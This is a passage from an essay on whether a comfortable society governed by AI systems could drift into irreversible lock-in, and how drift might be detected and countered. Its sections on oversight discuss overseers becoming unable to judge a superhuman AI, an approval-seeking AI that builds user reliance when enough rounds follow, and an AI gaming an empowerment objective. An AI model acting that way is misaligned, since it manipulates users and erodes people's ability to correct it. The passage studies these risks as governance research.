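A defender of the comfortable country can best reply by accepting Pettit's view of freedom but denying that the AI systems' power is unchecked. Pettit thinks a state can govern without dominating. It must not be able to keep people inside its borders, single out individuals for special treatment, or choose laws without regard to what citizens think. Checks on these powers include a right to leave, independent courts, elections, and ways to challenge decisions in court, in the media and through public protest.

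He tests whether the checks are good enough by imagining people who learn that the state will build a prison near their homes. If the checks are good enough, these people have good reason to see the decision as tough luck, and not necessarily as the work of officials who were hostile or indifferent to them. An AI system that applied published rules to everyone might pass this test more easily than human officials, who have friends and enemies.

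Rules protect people only if someone can enforce them. Rost considers a superintelligent system with a limited mandate, a human power to override it, and regular votes on whether to keep it. He argues that the override is not enough if people cannot use it in practice. Legislators can oversee a central bank because they and their advisers can judge its performance and replace its leaders. Even if the bank explains its decisions badly, it may still have to answer to a committee. With a vastly more capable AI, transparency, questioning and penalties could fail together, because each relies on the overseers' ability to judge what the system does.

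This is also a problem for the defence based on track records. If the system understands better than anyone which measures of success are worth using, people may need its help to judge whether it has succeeded. Rost's conclusion applies to AI far beyond human understanding, but an administration that mostly allocates flats might stay simple enough for people to check.

Pettit's paper also suggests how comfort could weaken these checks. He thinks citizens control a government as a team, by following plans that already exist, such as elections. In a footnote he criticises La Boétie for assuming that people who keep a tyrant in power by obeying him must be able to stop. They may have no shared plan for stopping, and so no reason to expect others to join in. By the same reasoning, a legal right to replace the AI systems may be of little use if nobody has used it for a century and nobody knows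 who is supposed to act first.

A society can also be stuck without anyone dominating it. Pettit distinguishes between an agent that could interfere with people now and the possibility that such an agent will appear. If politics had decayed, but neither the AI systems nor their owners could interfere at will, citizens would be at risk of domination but not yet dominated. The objection from non-domination therefore applies to a locked-in society that has a master, and much less to one that drifted into lock-in and has none.

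### Would you plug in?

Robert Nozick, whose account of coercion helped separate offers from threats, also asked whether anything matters to us besides our experiences. In his 1974 book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, and again in 1989, he imagined a machine that could give someone any experience she wanted, such as writing a great poem or loving and being loved. In the later version, she would enter for life and forget that she had entered. Everyone else could use a machine too, so nobody would need her to stay outside.

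Most people say they would refuse to enter the experience machine. Many philosophers concluded from this that contact with reality is good for us in itself, and that theories on which only experiences matter, such as hedonism, must be wrong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* points out that this is an inference to the best explanation. It fails if something else explains the refusals better.

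In 2010, Felipe De Brigard tested another explanation by asking students to imagine that they were already in a machine and could leave. Each version of the question went to only 24 students. When told that their real life was in a maximum-security prison, 13 percent chose reality. About half did when he said nothing about their real life or said they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco. If people cared only about reality, it should not matter much which life they started in. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, argues that attachment to the status quo and dislike of risk may influence these choices.

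Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, tried to separate these influences. With Nozick's 1974 scenario, 84 percent preferred reality, but about a third of them had ignored its rules, for instance by worrying that the machine would break down. The share choosing reality fell by about 16 points when Weijers removed some distractions, and by about 12 more when people chose for a stranger. It fell by about another 12, to 45 percent, when the stranger had already spent half her life in a machine, so that neither life was the status quo.

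Attachment to the status quo therefore seems to explain only part of the intuition. Nearly half of these participants still chose reality for a stranger who would have enjoyed the machine more, which is hard to reconcile with hedonism. Other philosophers have tried to avoid the bias by comparing two lives that feel the same, one real and one in a machine. In a 2017 experiment by Rowland, more than 90 percent preferred the real one, but participants were not given the option to answer that the two were equally good, as a hedonist would.

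The comfortable country differs from the experience machine because its flats, doctors and friendships are real. It is closer to the "experience pill" in a 2018 study by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven, a hypothetical pill that makes people feel much better without changing how they perceive the world. In the study, 29 percent of participants said they would enter the machine, while 53 percent said they would take the pill.

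Nozick's argument has more force if people are wrong about something that matters to them. The philosopher Shelly Kagan imagined a businessman who dies happy, believing that his family and colleagues love him, when they have deceived him for their own gain. A citizen is in a similar position if she believes that her vote decides the budget when the AI systems ignore the result, or if she wrongly believes that her AI companion loves her. Citizens who know that they have handed over the budget are not deceived in this way.

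De Brigard's result also weakens the defence of the comfortable country. If people tend to prefer whichever life they already have, citizens who endorse AI administration may do so partly because it is familiar. It would help to ask people in a similar, human-governed country which system they prefer. If each population preferred its own, neither preference would be much evidence of which system was better.

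### Mistakes that nobody can repair

In 1959 Swiss men voted two to one against letting women vote in national elections. Switzerland was rich, peaceful and free, and its men voted more often than almost anyone else in the world. They reversed the decision in 1971. Men in the canton of Appenzell Innerrhoden still voted to keep women out of cantonal politics in April 1990, and the federal supreme court overruled them that November.

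If Switzerland had lost the ability to change in 1960, when women could not vote in federal elections, its voters might have remained content. This is the main problem with using contentment to defend lock-in. A society is probably making some serious moral mistakes. Its members might recognise them if they kept arguing, but they can correct them only if their institutions can still change. Besides the contented members themselves, the victims could include foreigners who mine the country's metals, animals on its farms, people not yet born, or AI systems, if these turn out to have interests.

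In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) argues that we should act as if we had almost no idea what the best feasible futures look like, because so much moral progress may lie ahead. He wants society to reach a state from which it could find its way to something near the best, rather than aim at a particular utopia. He calls this state "viatopia". It would probably have a very low risk of catastrophe, room for many moral views, many possible futures still open, and careful ways of making big decisions. The comfortable country might have a low risk of catastrophe, but if it could no longer change, it would have given up most of the other features.

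The best reply is that an open society can also get worse, since voters who can abolish slavery can also bring it back. Suppose a society that is wrong about some question has a chance *r* of correcting itself in each generation, and one that is right has a chance *d* of going wrong. In the long run, an open society will be right *r* / (*r* + *d*) of the time, which is 80 percent if *r* is 20 percent and *d* is 5 percent. A society that froze its answer today would keep it forever, right or wrong. Freezing therefore gives better odds if the society is 90 percent likely to be right now, but staying open is better if it is only 60 percent likely.

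This reply is strong for questions on which people can be very confident, such as whether slavery is wrong. But they can protect those answers without freezing everything else. Germany's constitution has barred any amendment to its protection of human dignity since 1949, while the rest of German law has changed constantly. The reply is much weaker for questions that nobody has thought to ask yet, because a society can hardly claim to be 90 percent likely to be right about them. People also misjudge how likely they are to be right. The Swiss men who voted against women's suffrage in 1959 were presumably quite confident in their answer.

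### Receiving instead of acting

Some critics would object to the comfortable country even if it treated everyone well. In *The Rise of the Robots and the Crisis of Moral Patiency*, Danaher argues that robots and AI will make people less able and less willing to act as responsible moral agents, which would undermine a central value of liberal democracies. He thinks people would remain agents but live more like moral patients. *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence and the Crisis of Moral Passivity*, a response to Danaher, quotes his definition of a moral patient as a being with moral status that "does not take ownership over the moral content of its own existence".

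The obvious reply to Danaher's worry is that people also exercise moral judgment in private life. Someone who has never thought about the public budget still needs it to raise a child, forgive a friend or sit with a dying parent. The worry is more serious if people ask an AI assistant what to do in these cases as well.

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a world where technology has solved all practical problems. Losing paid work is the smaller difficulty, since people could fill their days with sport, gardening and children. The larger one is that much of what people do in their spare time would also lose its practical point if a pill could keep them fit and a robot was better at comforting their babies. Bostrom thinks life could still be very good, because people could enjoy pleasure, beauty and activities they value for their own sake. They could also give themselves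 artificial purposes, as golfers do when they agree not to carry the ball to the hole by hand. And some purposes would still require a particular person, as when someone wants a friend at her wedding and not a substitute.

Self-government may be a purpose of this last kind. An AI system might choose the best site for a town's library, but the choice wouldn't be the town's own. If people made such decisions themselves, even if only for the satisfaction, as people run marathons although they have cars, they would stay in practice at governing. This gives a town a reason to keep some decisions for itself, even when it would decide slightly worse than the AI. It doesn't show that people who would rather play golf are living badly.

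### A vote every ten years

Suppose the comfortable country holds a referendum every ten years on whether to keep AI administration. Before each one, everybody receives an accurate account of the systems' record, including whom they have harmed, and of what human government would be like. In each of the last twenty referendums, turnout was high and 80 percent voted to keep the systems.

Whether the vote could change anything matters a great deal. With a working vote, human officials would regularly practise running each department, and people would take over within a year if the systems lost. With an empty vote, the law would require the same handover, but nobody would be able to carry it out. The results could be identical for two centuries. But accurately informed voters in an empty vote would know that a No could not take effect, and some might then vote Yes just to avoid chaos.

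If voters could restore human government and choose not to, that largely answers Elster's objection that people may say they don't want something only because they can't have it. The objection still applies to people who say they never wanted human government if their votes couldn't bring it back.

Pettit would want more than a working vote, because a slave who could choose a new master every ten years would still have a master in between. Citizens would also need courts and a parliament that could stop the AI systems within days. With these protections, AI administration would probably not dominate anyone, but people could vote the protections away. Rost describes how legislatures that see an AI system perform well might give it one more area of policy at a time. Each transfer would have democratic approval, but after enough of them, human officials might have no department left in which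 to practise governing.

Accurate information removes the kind of deception that makes Kagan's businessman pitiable, but it doesn't remove attachment to the familiar. If that attachment raised support for the status quo by 12 percentage points, as it did in Weijers's experiment, subtracting it would leave an 80 percent majority at 68 percent but reduce a 55 percent majority to 43 percent. It is only a guess that the effect would be the same size here.

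The moral-error argument still has some force even if voters can change how they are governed. They could correct a moral mistake, but only if they wanted to, and some of the possible victims, such as foreigners, animals and AI systems, don't vote. This is a serious objection, although it applies to every democracy that humans run. If voting couldn't change anything, the victims would have no remedy even if every voter took their side.

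Danaher's worry applies whatever kind of vote it is. Someone could spend her whole life receiving services and make perhaps six political decisions. Free people disagree about whether that is a bad life. If they have heard the arguments and can still change course, a critic can try to persuade them but has little reason to call their society a trap.

A young woman who wants human government and loses a working vote by 80 to 20 has suffered an ordinary political defeat, and she can try again in ten years. If the vote could not have changed who governs, she would have lost even if everyone had agreed with her.

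## Which signs would show the drift early?

Before the referendum, the young woman who wants human government would want to know whether a win could change who governs. She couldn't learn this from the usual statistics, because a free and well-run society has few protests and satisfied citizens, and so does a society that can no longer change. If 90 percent of people in the comfortable country told a pollster that they liked how it was run, that result would fit both kinds of society equally well, so it shouldn't change anyone's mind about which kind the country is.

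*Memetic Capture* (2026), a policy paper about AI's effect on culture, adds that people may not notice a loss, because they judge cultural change by values they got from their culture. If AI-made films, books and companions slowly alter those values, people may come to want different things. Complaints, boycotts and elections only work if someone feels a loss first. The paper treats economic and political losses as easier to recognise. That contrast seems too sharp, because parents complain constantly about what phones are doing to childhood, and a voter may never learn that her vote has stopped mattering. Still, any measure that relies on complaints will miss some of the drift.

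### What existing data can show

Strikes are one of the easiest forms of voice to count. In the United States, 30 large stoppages began in 2025 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Major Work Stoppages in 2025*, 2026), compared with 470 in 1952 and 5 in 2009. The count is volatile, with 7 in 2017 and 33 in 2023 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *30 major work stoppages began in 2025 and idled 306,800 workers*, 2026). It covers only stoppages of at least 1,000 workers, and the Economic Policy Institute's *A growing number of workers went on strike in 2025* (2026) calls it a likely undercount. It also includes lockouts, in which the employer stops the work (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *More work stoppages in state and local government than private industry*, 2026).

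Unions weakened and factory jobs became scarcer during the long fall in the number of strikes since 1952, so the fall may not be a sign of growing comfort. The lowest count came during a deep recession, when workers were probably more frightened than comfortable. In an AI-governed society, the count would fall to almost nothing once few people had jobs, however angry they were.

Complaint rates have a similar problem. Sahoo suggests tracking how often people challenge AI decisions and treats a falling rate as a sign of decay. But the rate would also fall if the systems made fewer mistakes, and it would rise if personal AI agents filed complaints automatically. Tracking what share of challenges succeed would help, as would having an independent panel recheck a random sample of those that fail. If the panel agreed with most of the rejections, a low success rate would be less worrying.

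The best-known source on elections and civil liberties is V-Dem (2026), a research project whose latest dataset has several hundred indicators and five indices of democracy. According to a summary by SweDev (2026), V-Dem's 2026 report found that democracy worldwide had fallen back to its late-1970s level. V-Dem is well suited to detecting censorship, rigged vote counts and jailed opponents, but the comfortable country has none of these. It would probably score well on most of the indices, and its participation score might be the only one to drop.

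V-Dem also relies partly on experts' judgments. It weights each expert's answers by the expert's confidence and agreement with other experts, according to *The Chart That Made My Stomach Drop*, an article in the newsletter The Preamble. This is a sensible way to reduce error, but the first expert to notice that a parliament could no longer write a budget might count for less than colleagues who hadn't noticed.

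A regulator could measure exit from AI providers the way Britain's Current Account Switch Service does for banks, by publishing how many people switch and which providers gain or lose customers. The gains and losses would show whether dissatisfied customers are only circulating among providers, as Hirschman described. Low switching might just mean that people like what they have, so the regulator should also pay a few hundred people to switch and record how long it takes and what they lose. If switching takes ten minutes and hardly anyone does it, most people are probably satisfied, but if it takes three weeks, the low rate is uninformative. Low emigration doesn't show satisfaction either if every other country works the same way, because people then have little reason to leave.

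Tax data give a rough measure of citizens' leverage over the government. In the average OECD country, personal income taxes and social security contributions bring in about half of all tax revenue. But personal income tax also covers dividends and capital gains, so that share could stay at half even if all jobs disappeared and everyone lived on dividends from AI companies. The share of revenue that comes from taxes on wages is therefore a better measure.

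*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that governments should tax the use of AI before AI revenue removes their incentive to look after people. It compares such governments with oil states and claims that most people in countries such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is untrue. Saudi citizens are mostly well provided for, although the state needs few of their taxes. A low share of revenue from taxes on wages is therefore evidence that citizens have weak leverage over the state, but not of how generously the state provides for them.

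Governments already publish how many officials they employ and how long those officials stay, but these figures are weak evidence of capacity if the officials only approve what AI systems have prepared. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) suggests measuring what share of actions AI systems start and how often humans override them. However, the override rate alone doesn't show how many mistakes the staff miss. If the AI makes mistakes in 2 percent of cases and the staff catch them all, they override 2 percent of decisions. They also override 2 percent if the AI makes mistakes in 10 percent of cases and they catch only a fifth of them.

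Auditors could test human oversight by planting errors and counting how many the staff find. Airports test their security screeners this way, with software that adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of harmless bags. The count would also give regulators a measure that current rules lack. *The Human Utility Factor* (2026) points out that the European Union's AI Act lists five abilities that human overseers should have, but the technical standards needed to check for them do not yet exist.

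Revision is the hardest sign to count. The Comparative Constitutions Project records when countries replace or amend their constitutions, but these records can miss political change. Japan has changed enormously under its 1947 constitution without ever amending it. Counting rule changes could also mislead, because an AI administration might rewrite thousands of rules a month without any human asking it to. A more revealing measure would be how often people reverse a policy against the AI systems' advice. The Dutch government made a comparable reversal, though without AI advice, when it decided in 2008 to return to paper ballots after campaigners showed that its voting machines were insecure. One reversal against AI advice would be good evidence that a society can still change course, but twenty years without one could mean only that the advice was good.

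### Telling contentment from inability

These series mostly record what people do when they have little reason to act. Researchers can test what people do when they have a reason, either by giving them one or by studying a moment when something else has given them one.

Service failures can reveal the drift early. If an AI system stops allocating clinic appointments in some districts for a week, researchers can compare complaints there with complaints elsewhere. A rise shows that people still know how to object. How officials respond is more informative, because they may be unable to do anything except wait for the system to restart. If people say in private that they suffered but nobody complains, they have probably stopped believing that complaining works. Even a large protest is limited evidence that people want political change, since they may want their clinic back without wanting to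 change who runs it.

When an AI system goes offline, a quick recovery in people's work can mean that they managed without AI or that they found another way to reach it. ChatGPT went offline in Italy in the spring of 2023 after the country's data regulator intervened. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian programmers' output on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by about half for two working days and then recovered, while the use of tools for getting around blocks increased.

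A gentler test is to encourage people to take part and see whether they continue. In Chen and Yang's experiment, students kept reading foreign news after a few paid quizzes, so their earlier indifference was easy to change. A similar experiment could add Gaventa's test for powerlessness. Researchers would pay randomly chosen people to attend two budget meetings, then stop paying. Half would attend meetings that only give advice, and half would attend meetings that can overrule the AI systems. If both groups keep coming, people had underestimated how much politics would interest them. If only the group with the power to overrule keeps coming, powerlessness had kept some of them away. If neither group does, contentment becomes a more likely explanation, although the meetings may just have been dull.

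None of this reveals views that people are unwilling to express, but a list experiment can detect such preference falsification. People in one random group see four harmless statements and report how many they agree with, but not which ones. People in a second group see the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "humans should take back the budget". If the first group averages 2.1 and the second 2.5, about 40 percent of people agree with the sensitive statement, though no individual has revealed her view.

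In early 2015 Timothy Frye, Scott Gehlbach and two colleagues used this method in Russia and estimated support for Vladimir Putin at about 80 percent, within ten points of what people said when asked directly. Their later work suggests that a longer list can lower the estimate even when people have nothing to hide. The method is also imprecise, with a margin of error of about nine percentage points when each group has 1,000 people and their answers vary by a typical amount.

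In a country without repression, the list and the direct question should give similar results. A large gap would be a sign of social pressure or unreported penalties. But a list can only uncover opinions people already have, so it would not detect that someone has never imagined a human-written budget.

### Drills without AI

It is easier to test whether people could run a service without AI, because a government can have them try. It could pick a department at random, switch off its AI systems for a week without warning, and record how long each payment takes, how many are wrong, and how often the staff have to ring a retired colleague. If the staff knew about the drill beforehand, it would mainly measure how well they had prepared. Officials should start with services where delays do little harm. If they keep postponing the drill because it seems too dangerous, the postponement is also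 a sign of drift.

Drills may also preserve the skills they test. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, model this with *H*, human capability from 0 to 1, and *D*, the share of tasks people delegate to AI:

d*H*/d*t* = *α*(*H* + *ε*)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − *βHD*

The first term represents learning. People improve at the tasks they still do themselves, and they learn faster if they already have some skill. The small constant *ε*, set at 0.01, lets them relearn a skill they have lost completely. The second term represents forgetting, which increases with delegation. Unlike Sahoo's equation, this one allows skills to recover. In a second equation, people delegate more when AI is more capable than they are and when others delegate.

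In their simulations, capability stays above 0.8 as long as AI capability, on a scale where 1 matches human experts, is below 0.80. It then falls steeply, to 0.16 when AI reaches 0.90. Requiring people to do some tasks without AI helps:

| Share of tasks done without AI | Human capability when AI is at 0.90 |
|---|---|
| No requirement | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.22 |
| 20% | 0.31 |
| 30% | 0.42 |
| 40% | 0.53 |

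A 20 percent rule preserves 92 percent more capability than no rule, as Park and colleagues emphasise, but it still leaves people with less than a third of full capability. Only the 40 percent rule takes them past 0.5, the level the researchers use as a mark of resilience.

The paper's account of recovery is too pessimistic by its own equation. If people stop delegating altogether, they go from nothing to half of full capability in about 4.6/*α*, because learning speeds up as they improve. That is less than a twentieth of the paper's estimate for relearning from nothing, which is on the order of 1/(*αε*), or 100/*α*. In the model, the bigger obstacle is that people have little reason to stop delegating while AI remains better than they are.

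The evidence that people forget skills is better than the evidence for a threshold. In one study that Park and colleagues use, doctors who had worked with AI for 12 weeks detected 21 percent fewer precancerous growths after it was taken away. Each case gives only one estimate of how fast a skill fades, and Park and colleagues call the threshold a hypothesis. By their benchmarks, AI passed it in 2023 or 2024, so watching for its approach would be of little use now. Regular drills without AI would show whether skills are collapsing.

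### Can one number measure human influence?

A formal measure of influence would make it easier to compare societies or follow one over time. In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, Oberman (2026) compares several measures for a person who takes advice from an AI. He wants a measure that needs no assumptions about which goals are likely, counts a person's ability to steer events but not her luck, equals zero for an adviser whose messages have no effect, and can express a loss of power as a number.

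| Measure of power | What it counts | Oberman's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Average achievable value | How well someone could do, averaged over many possible goals | Depends on how likely each goal is assumed to be, and counts luck as power |
| Empowerment | How much someone's actions can affect future states | Ignores whether she wants any of those futures |
| Dominance | Whether one person can reach every future another can | Can't rank someone rich but housebound against someone poor but mobile |

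Oberman's alternative is what a person can guarantee for herself whatever the adviser says. Suppose that each day a woman can do something she values, worth 1, or something easier, worth 0. Let *r* be her reliance, the share of days on which she does whatever the AI recommends. At worst, the AI recommends the easy option every time, so her guaranteed value is 1 − *r* a day. If each day's conversation removes 1 percent of her remaining independence and she regains none of it, *r* rises from 0 to 63 percent after 100 days, and her guaranteed value falls to 0.37 a day.

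The AI might never misuse this. It could recommend the valued activity every day, and her life would go as well as before. Her satisfaction would stay at 1 while her guarantee fell to 0.37, and ordinary surveys miss this difference. Oberman says of a benevolent adviser, "Kindness does not restore the guarantee". He presents his measure as a mathematical version of Pettit's idea of freedom as non-domination.

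He also shows why checking an AI only at launch is not enough. In his example, an AI that seeks the user's approval can send a message that builds reliance. This lowers approval by 0.1 units now and raises it by 0.01 in every later round, and the AI values each round at 95 percent of the one before. The AI comes out ahead only if at least 15 rounds follow. An AI whose memory resets after 15 rounds therefore does best by just answering questions, while one whose memory resets after 16 does best by starting with a message that builds reliance.

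Oberman's measure has gaps that matter for soft lock-in. It leaves out changes in what people want, the kind of power Lukes thought would leave no grievance. It also leaves out people who use advice to form their own plans, and the fading of their skills. The measure concerns one person and one adviser, and nobody can observe *r* directly. Researchers could estimate *r* by secretly varying the advice, as Shaw and Nave did.

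*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) bases its measure of human power on people's ability to reach a wide variety of goals, taking account of their beliefs, social norms and limited rationality. Its purpose is more ambitious, since an AI system would use the measure as its objective, increasing human power and sharing it fairly. The paper acknowledges that this could create some undesirable incentives. The AI would also have reason to raise the score in ways its designers did not intend, so someone other than the AI would have to check whether people had really gained influence.

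In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) define an index of human agency for whole societies, from 0 (no meaningful influence) to 1 (strong influence). They say the scale is not calibrated. It doesn't specify whose influence counts or which decisions people must be able to challenge, so nobody can yet score a country. The rates of risky Claude conversations that Sharma and colleagues reported can't provide a score either, because they describe individual exchanges.

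The more useful part of Sienicki and Sienicki's paper separates how much influence people have now from the chance that they will lose it permanently. People in a country facing an emergency might have little influence now but still be likely to recover it. In the comfortable country, people's influence might look healthy for years while the chance of losing it permanently grew. Sienicki and Sienicki also suggest that separate measures may be more informative than a single score. If economic benefits rise from 0.5 to 0.9 while people's power to challenge decisions falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the average stays at 0.7.

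One proposal is to estimate specific rates, such as how often people detect a specified danger in time and how often they then stop it. If officials notice 80 percent of serious errors while they can still act, and correct half of those, they prevent 40 percent. Training officials to notice more errors could raise that to 50 percent at most, so the money might do more good if spent on helping them act.

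### Slow recovery as a warning

Some systems recover from shocks more slowly when they are close to a sudden change. *Early warning signals of infectious disease transitions*, a review, calls this critical slowing down. Suppose a scandal reduces trust in government by 10 points. After three months, 1.25 points of the loss are left if half of what remains disappears each month, but 7.3 points are left if only a tenth does. Slow recovery also makes monthly data swing more widely and each month look more like the last, so researchers can look for it without waiting for a scandal. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* describes the sudden changes that ecologists hope to anticipate, such as fishery collapses. Park and colleagues suggest looking for the same signals in data on human skills.

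Slow recovery might be a useful warning sign for skills if a threshold exists. It is much less suitable for politics, because a society can drift into lock-in without ever being close to a sudden change. In politics, slow recovery might instead warn of a revolution, which would show that the society was not locked in. A thoroughly locked-in society might recover very quickly, with satisfaction back to normal a week after every scandal.

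False alarms are also common. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identified classes of systems that always show the signals even though no sudden change is coming. *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical* found no slowing down before stock market crashes. Prices became more variable before every crash in the study, but also seven times when no crash followed.

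The signals can also fail to appear. Before Europe's second wave of COVID-19, most of the indicators fell when they should have risen, because conditions had changed too fast for the system to settle after the first wave, according to *Overlapping timescales obscure early warning signals of the second COVID-19 wave*. When one system can push another over a threshold, researchers may get a warning for the first and none for the second, according to *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (2025). For instance, if a collapse in jobs led to a collapse in political organisation, economists might predict the job losses without anyone predicting the political collapse.

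Politics also produces few data points. A country that votes every four years holds only 25 elections in a century, too few to show reliably that recovery is slowing.

### How much is one sign worth?

Suppose that 10 percent of societies like the comfortable country are drifting towards lock-in, and that a sign such as a long fall in successful complaints appears in 80 percent of drifting societies and 30 percent of healthy ones. Among 100 societies, 8 of the 10 drifting ones have the sign, but so do 27 of the 90 healthy ones. So 8 of the 35 societies with the sign, or about 23 percent, are drifting.

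If a society also shows a second sign with the same rates, the chance that it is drifting rises to about 44 percent, because on average 6.4 of the 10 drifting societies and 8.1 of the 90 healthy ones have both signs. This assumes that the two signs are independent within each group, meaning that having the first makes the second no more or less likely.

Signs of drift are rarely independent. Turnout and party membership, for example, might both fall because young people have moved their politics online. If every society with the first sign also has the second, the second adds nothing and the probability of drift stays at 23 percent. If instead the second sign appears in 90 percent of drifting societies that have the first and in 60 percent of healthy societies that have it, the probability rises only to about 31 percent. Twenty indicators could therefore provide little more information than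 three or four of them.

A sign that healthy societies seldom show is usually more useful. If half of drifting societies fail a surprise drill without AI but only 5 percent of healthy ones do, one failure raises the probability of drift from 10 percent to about 53 percent, a larger increase than two of the weaker signs produce together. A reasonable set of indicators would therefore include at least one drill or planted-error test alongside the published statistics.

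These rates are invented, and nobody can estimate the real ones, because no one has observed a society known to be locked in. The arithmetic is still useful for deciding what to do next. At 23 percent, a government could reasonably pay for a drill before redesigning its tax system.

### Matching responses to signs

If the share of revenue from wages is falling, people need another source of leverage while they can still demand one. Shared ownership of AI companies could provide it if the shares carry votes. A dividend without votes would give people an income but leave them as dependent as residents of an oil state. But shareholders can't go on strike, and a later parliament could cancel even voting shares, much as Alaska's legislature cut the state's dividend.

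If people seldom reverse a policy, parliament could put expiry dates on the powers it delegates, so that keeping an AI system in charge requires a new vote. But renewal can become routine. Congress gave several surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 an expiry date and renewed them repeatedly, until some lapsed in March 2020 because the House and the Senate could not agree. Parliament also can't credibly let a power lapse if nobody else can do the work, so it needs a human-run fallback.

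If switching is slow and difficult, the response is to make data portable. Since 2018, people in the European Union have had a right to transfer data they gave one company to a competitor. This right does not generally cover what the company has inferred about them, which may account for most of the value of a long-used AI assistant. Portability also does little if all the providers behave alike, and people who can leave easily may press less for improvements, as Hirschman observed with Nigeria's railways.

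When drills fail, institutions need fallbacks that people can run themselves. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend having expertise, independent infrastructure and workable alternatives in place well before a crisis. The Dutch could quickly return to paper ballots, partly because counting them takes little training. A tax system or a hospital would need staff who practise regularly, and some of their work would be slower or worse than the AI's. In 2015 the US Naval Academy resumed teaching navigation by the stars, partly in case an enemy disabled GPS, although its officers would almost never need the skill.

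A fall in voice is a reason to run the experiment with the budget meetings, and to let people outside the AI administration design it and publish the results. The fall alone doesn't justify a remedy, because it has too many possible causes.
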